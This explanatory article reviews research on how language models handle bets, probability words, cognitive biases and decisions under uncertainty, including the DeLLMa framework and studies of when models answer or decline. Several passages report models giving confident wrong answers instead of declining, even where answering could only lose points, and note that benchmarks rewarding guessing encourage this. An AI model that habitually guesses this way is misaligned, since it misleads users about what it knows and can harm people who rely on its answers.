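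The review counts thirteen humanlike biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) in these models, including loss aversion and the framing effect, where the wording of a choice changes the decision. Seven others were absent, including the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. The count of thirteen is loose, because the review lists the certainty effect separately from a "preference for certainty in subjective tasks" and combines findings from different models, so no single model showed all thirteen.

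In one study, GPT-3.5 made more consistent budgeting decisions than people did, but its performance fell significantly when the researchers presented prices in a less standard way. Tang and Kejriwal see this as a sign that the models depend on familiar presentations. That would also fit with ChatGPT doing better with dollars than with watches and eggs. Another study found that models were more biased after being trained to follow instructions, so the training that makes a model more useful may also make its choices less rational.

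Kejriwal and Ke Shen, then his doctoral student, also treated a model's choice between answering a question and abstaining as a decision under risk in *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (2024). In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal then studied words for probabilities, such as "likely", which a bettor has to turn into rough numbers before weighing a bet. They gave models sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", asked for the probability of the event, and compared the answers for 17 phrases with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the survey on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Both matched people on "about even", and GPT-4 also matched them on "almost certain", but GPT-4's median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 percentage points.

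Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse skill. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency. It scored almost perfectly on one, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase as the confidence levels changed, and it scored much lower on a stricter measure that does not reward this. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Tang and Kejriwal had hoped might help with bets, significantly improved GPT-4's score on only one of the four measures.

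The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. In an April 2026 university news story, *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, Ballon reports that 13 of 17 phrases were mismatched, without specifying the model. He writes that a person might take "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. A gap of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a ticket costs $70 and pays $100 if a "likely" event happens. At two-thirds, the buyer loses about $3 on average, and at four-fifths the buyer gains $10. Kejriwal told Ballon that a system should ask what the user means by such a word, or at least show how it is interpreting the word.

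## Whether newer models choose well enough to be relied on

### What Kejriwal told the public

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to general readers, Kejriwal presented the bet experiment as a reason for caution. He argued that people respond to language models as though the models think, because their text is fluent. A system that balanced costs and benefits well might do better than people at planning around supply chain disruptions, managing inventory or giving financial advice. But he wrote that if companies use language models for such work, people need to "guide, review and edit" the results. He also wanted caution in high-stakes uses until researchers can give the models a general sense of rationality. He told Anderson that many of the people using the models "don't really understand them".

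The coin experiment included only BERT and three similar models, none of them a chatbot. Kejriwal's article attributes the result to "models like BERT" and mentions ChatGPT separately. Anderson's less careful story opens with ChatGPT, then describes how Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and blames this on the model's inability to weigh gains against losses. It ends with a warning about chatbots "built on these language models". A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT had failed the coin test.

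The public figures are also inconsistent. Kejriwal wrote that accuracy fell by over 25 per cent when cards or dice replaced the coin, but he told Anderson it fell by 15 to 20 per cent. In the preprint, average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points.

### From a coin toss to a consequential decision

Kejriwal argues that most decisions can be framed as bets, and that a model has to handle simple bets before anyone can trust it with complicated ones. The models he tested could not handle simple bets in general, so he warns against relying on such models when much is at stake.

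The second step is plausible for people. Someone who can't see that a chance of a diamond is worth risking a pen will probably not manage a warehouse well. It is less plausible for language models, whose skills don't build on one another in the same order. ChatGPT solved a nested bet in dollars after refusing to stake an egg for a watch. Inventory software mostly deals in prices and quantities, so the refusal is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT would manage inventory.

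The question format can also make a model look irrational. The four small models trained on bet questions may have improved partly because they learned to understand the questions. Newer models show a similar effect. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) told the open models not to reason, because many of them would otherwise calculate the expected values and always pick the option with the higher one. The same model can therefore look erratic or rational depending on whether it may write out its steps. Erratic choices are a problem for a user who needs quick answers, whatever the cause, but they are much easier to fix if the model only needs to write out its calculations.

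The last difficulty is that the odds of a coin toss are known, but a farmer choosing a crop has to estimate both the odds and the value of each outcome. A model could calculate perfectly and still choose badly because its estimates were poor.

### Choices with stated odds

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave three psychological tests to five models and 360 people, with 120 people taking each test. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

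In the first test, players draw cards from four decks and have to discover which decks pay best in the long run. All five models did better than the human participants. In another test, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human participants, and the other models beat them.

The remaining test is the closest to Tang and Kejriwal's bets. Players see ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. They pick the colour they think hides it and stake between 5 and 95 per cent of their score on that choice. All five models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't when the split was close. The two highest scorers, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked around 90 per cent whatever the split. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30 per cent and scored lower than the human participants.

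"Near-optimal" here means close to the highest expected score, which is not always a sensible goal. With six red boxes and four blue ones, staking 95 per cent on red raises the score by 19 per cent on average, but four times in ten it leaves the player with a twentieth of what they had. One win and one loss at that stake leave less than 10 per cent of the starting score (1.95 × 0.05), compared with 94 per cent at a stake of one quarter (1.25 × 0.75). People staked about a quarter when the split was close and raised their stakes as the odds improved. The models raised theirs much less. Li and colleagues point out that in people, failing to adjust bets to the odds is a sign of conditions such as addiction and depression. The models may just have been doing what the test rewards. A financial adviser who bet this way could ruin a client while maximizing the client's expected gain.

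In a later study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models, including newer ones, a choice between two gambles. They separated reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, from conversational models, which usually answer directly. They used three pairs of gambles, each in many versions, and compared the models' choices with those of 360 people in the United States and of an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

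The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the ideal agent's at between 0.86 and 1. For the leading conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the ideal. Some of the open models come in two versions, with and without extra training in mathematical reasoning, and the version with it was consistently closer to the ideal agent.

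Three pairs of gambles are a small sample, but the study of affect described earlier supports the same conclusion. In that study, GPT-5.2 chose almost perfectly between gambles and sure amounts. The better reasoning models now generally choose well in simple bets when the question states the odds and the amounts.

### Order, wording and vague odds

In the same experiment, Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the two gambles, presented the outcomes as gains or as losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. Most of these changes had little effect on the leading reasoning models. The conversational models often chose differently when only the order changed, and the switch between gains and losses affected them more than it affected people.

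Asking for an explanation did not reliably help. A one-sentence justification brought most of the conversational models closer to the ideal agent, but a mathematical one often worked less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind than with none. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking for mathematics may only make a model wordier if it has no training in mathematical reasoning.

Li and colleagues found more stability when they ran GPT-4o through 19 variants of each gambling test, including versions set in economic and medical contexts. Its overall pattern of decisions stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the later result, since GPT-4o is a conversational model. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can change its choices on particular gambles while still showing the same general pattern over 64 or 80 rounds.

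Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight human biases, using 220 scenario templates and about 2.8 million responses. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. Picking the second surgeon counts as framing bias, because 89 per cent of the first surgeon's patients survive. On average, the models gave biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases.

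Larger models tended to do better. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini avoided the biased answer in 26 per cent of framing cases, and the larger Phi-4 did so in 82 per cent. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but made the models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain.

Some of what Knipper and colleagues count as bias is open to dispute. Another of their examples offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they treat taking the sure 100 as biased. But a cautious chooser like Bernoulli's pauper could consistently take the sure 100. The surgeon example is stronger evidence of bias, because its wording hides which option is better.

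Wang and colleagues studied how models choose when odds are given in words instead of numbers. They offered seven models a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a phrase such as "likely". They varied the stated chance until a model picked each option about half the time, and took the stated chance at that point as the probability the model attached to the phrase. The table gives some of the results, with typical human interpretations from an earlier study.

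| Phrase | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| very likely | 90 | 68 | 52 | 83 |
| likely | 80 | 50 | 46 | 65 |
| possible | 60 | 4 | 4 | 55 |

The lowest stated chance was 5 per cent, so the 4s mean that GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose a 5 per cent chance of $100 over a "possible" $100. They may treat "possible" as almost no chance, or they may avoid vague odds whatever the phrase means, as people often do. The test can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, a user who writes "possible" instead of "a 60 per cent chance" could get the opposite advice.

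Wang and colleagues let GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but told them not to calculate expected values, and they made the five open models answer immediately. Without these restrictions, the models might have treated the phrases more sensibly.

The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities in a standard set of lottery questions with phrases, and found that the models' apparent attitudes to losses and probabilities shifted. Part of that shift may have occurred because some phrases were poor substitutes for the numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10 per cent chance, although the model had treated the phrase as about 46 per cent. The different readings of single phrases are the firmer result, and they agree with what Tang, Shen and Kejriwal found when they asked GPT-4 for probabilities directly.

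### Estimating the odds and the values

Even the reasoning models did worse when they had to infer the odds. In half of the comparison by Ge and colleagues, the models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs for each gamble instead of stated probabilities. Every leading model then chose less like the ideal agent. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most of the smaller open reasoning models also lost much of their advantage. People, by contrast, chose more like the ideal agent when they saw past payoffs.

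A short list can misrepresent the true odds, which may explain some of the change. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.1 also worked from short lists and its choices hardly changed.

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) posed problems closer to the ones Kejriwal had in mind. In one set, a farmer in California decides which fruit to plant, using a government market report from September 2021 and that year's prices and yields. In the other, an investor with two years of monthly share prices picks a stock to hold for December 2023. Each set has 120 problems, and the correct answer is the option that earned the most.

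When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for a decision, it often did worse than random guessing on problems with many options. Liu and colleagues found that it tended to echo the mood of the report and did not consider how things might turn out differently. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help much. Their alternative, DeLLMa, divides the decision into parts:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, such as the weather or next year's prices, with a few possible values for each.
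2. It rates how likely each value is, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities.
3. The program draws possible futures from those probabilities, and the model ranks combinations of a future and an action by how well they serve the user's goal.
4. The program turns the rankings into utilities, averages them for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

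With this procedure, GPT-4 got 73.3 per cent of the farming problems and 64.2 per cent of the stock problems right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3 and 35.0 per cent right when asked directly. Random choice would get about 30 per cent of the farming problems right, so o1-preview did barely better than chance on those.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the 120 farming problems are every possible selection of two or more fruits from the same seven, judged by the same year's results. The fruit that earned the most is an option in 63 of them, so a method that ranked it first would get at least 52 per cent right, even if it knew nothing about the other six. The stock problems also depend on one month's results for seven investments. One lucky or unlucky judgement could therefore change a score a lot, and a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Testing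 the procedure over many years and months would give a fairer comparison.

Regardless of these scores, DeLLMa also lets a reviewer see the probabilities and rankings behind a recommendation and challenge any that look wrong. This makes it much easier to follow Kejriwal's advice that people should review a model's work than when the model gives only a fluent paragraph.

### Answering a question as a bet

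A model also makes a bet whenever it chooses between answering a question and admitting that it doesn't know. Kejriwal and Shen had already treated this choice as a decision under risk. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, puts explicit payoffs on it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 8 and a refusal scores 0. With a probability p of being right, answering pays only if

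p − 8(1 − p) > 0, or p > 8/9

The model should therefore refuse unless it is at least 89 per cent sure.

To test only how well the models weigh payoffs, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the choice as a pure gamble. One of four identical boxes holds a prize, and the model can open a box or decline. This is close to Tang and Kejriwal's original bets, except that the question states the payoffs in points. The models declined between 93 and 100 per cent of the time when opening a box was a losing bet, and at most 8 per cent of the time when it was a winning one.

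The same models had done far worse in an earlier test, where the payoffs applied to graduate-level science questions. In the most extreme case, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused only 42 per cent of the questions, and the other two refused 6 or 7 per cent. Misjudging what they knew can't explain this, because refusing was the best choice however sure they were. The models could reason about expected value but mostly didn't when they also had a problem to solve. The researchers read 100 responses from each test and found such reasoning in 95 of the responses about gambles but only 4 of those about science questions.

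This is the clearest evidence against inferring too much from toy bets. Doing so here would mean trusting models too much, because a model that passes a gambling test may not weigh risks at all when the gamble is hidden inside another task.

The researchers got better results from six models by having them answer first, then state their confidence, and then decide in a third prompt whether to submit the answer. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where answering everything correctly scores 1. But a model that refused every question would have scored 0, so even the improved method was worse than never answering. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate steps.

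Those models are now old, but guessing is still common in current ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that fails to give a correct answer gives a wrong one, instead of declining or answering in part. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

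The 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which include those it declined to answer. At that rate, a model that got 65 out of 100 questions right would give about 21 wrong answers. A high rate does not prove that a model bets badly, because a guess can be worth making if errors carry a small penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames tests that give credit for correct answers and deduct nothing for wrong ones. Guessing has the highest expected score on such tests, which encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question.

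How much guessing is reasonable depends on how much an error harms the user. The firm's published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 per cent correctly and 22 per cent wrongly. If errors do no harm, Fable 5.1 is the better choice. If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses one, Carbon leads by 54 points to 46 per hundred questions. If an error loses eight points, Carbon scores about 22 and Fable 5.1 about −108.
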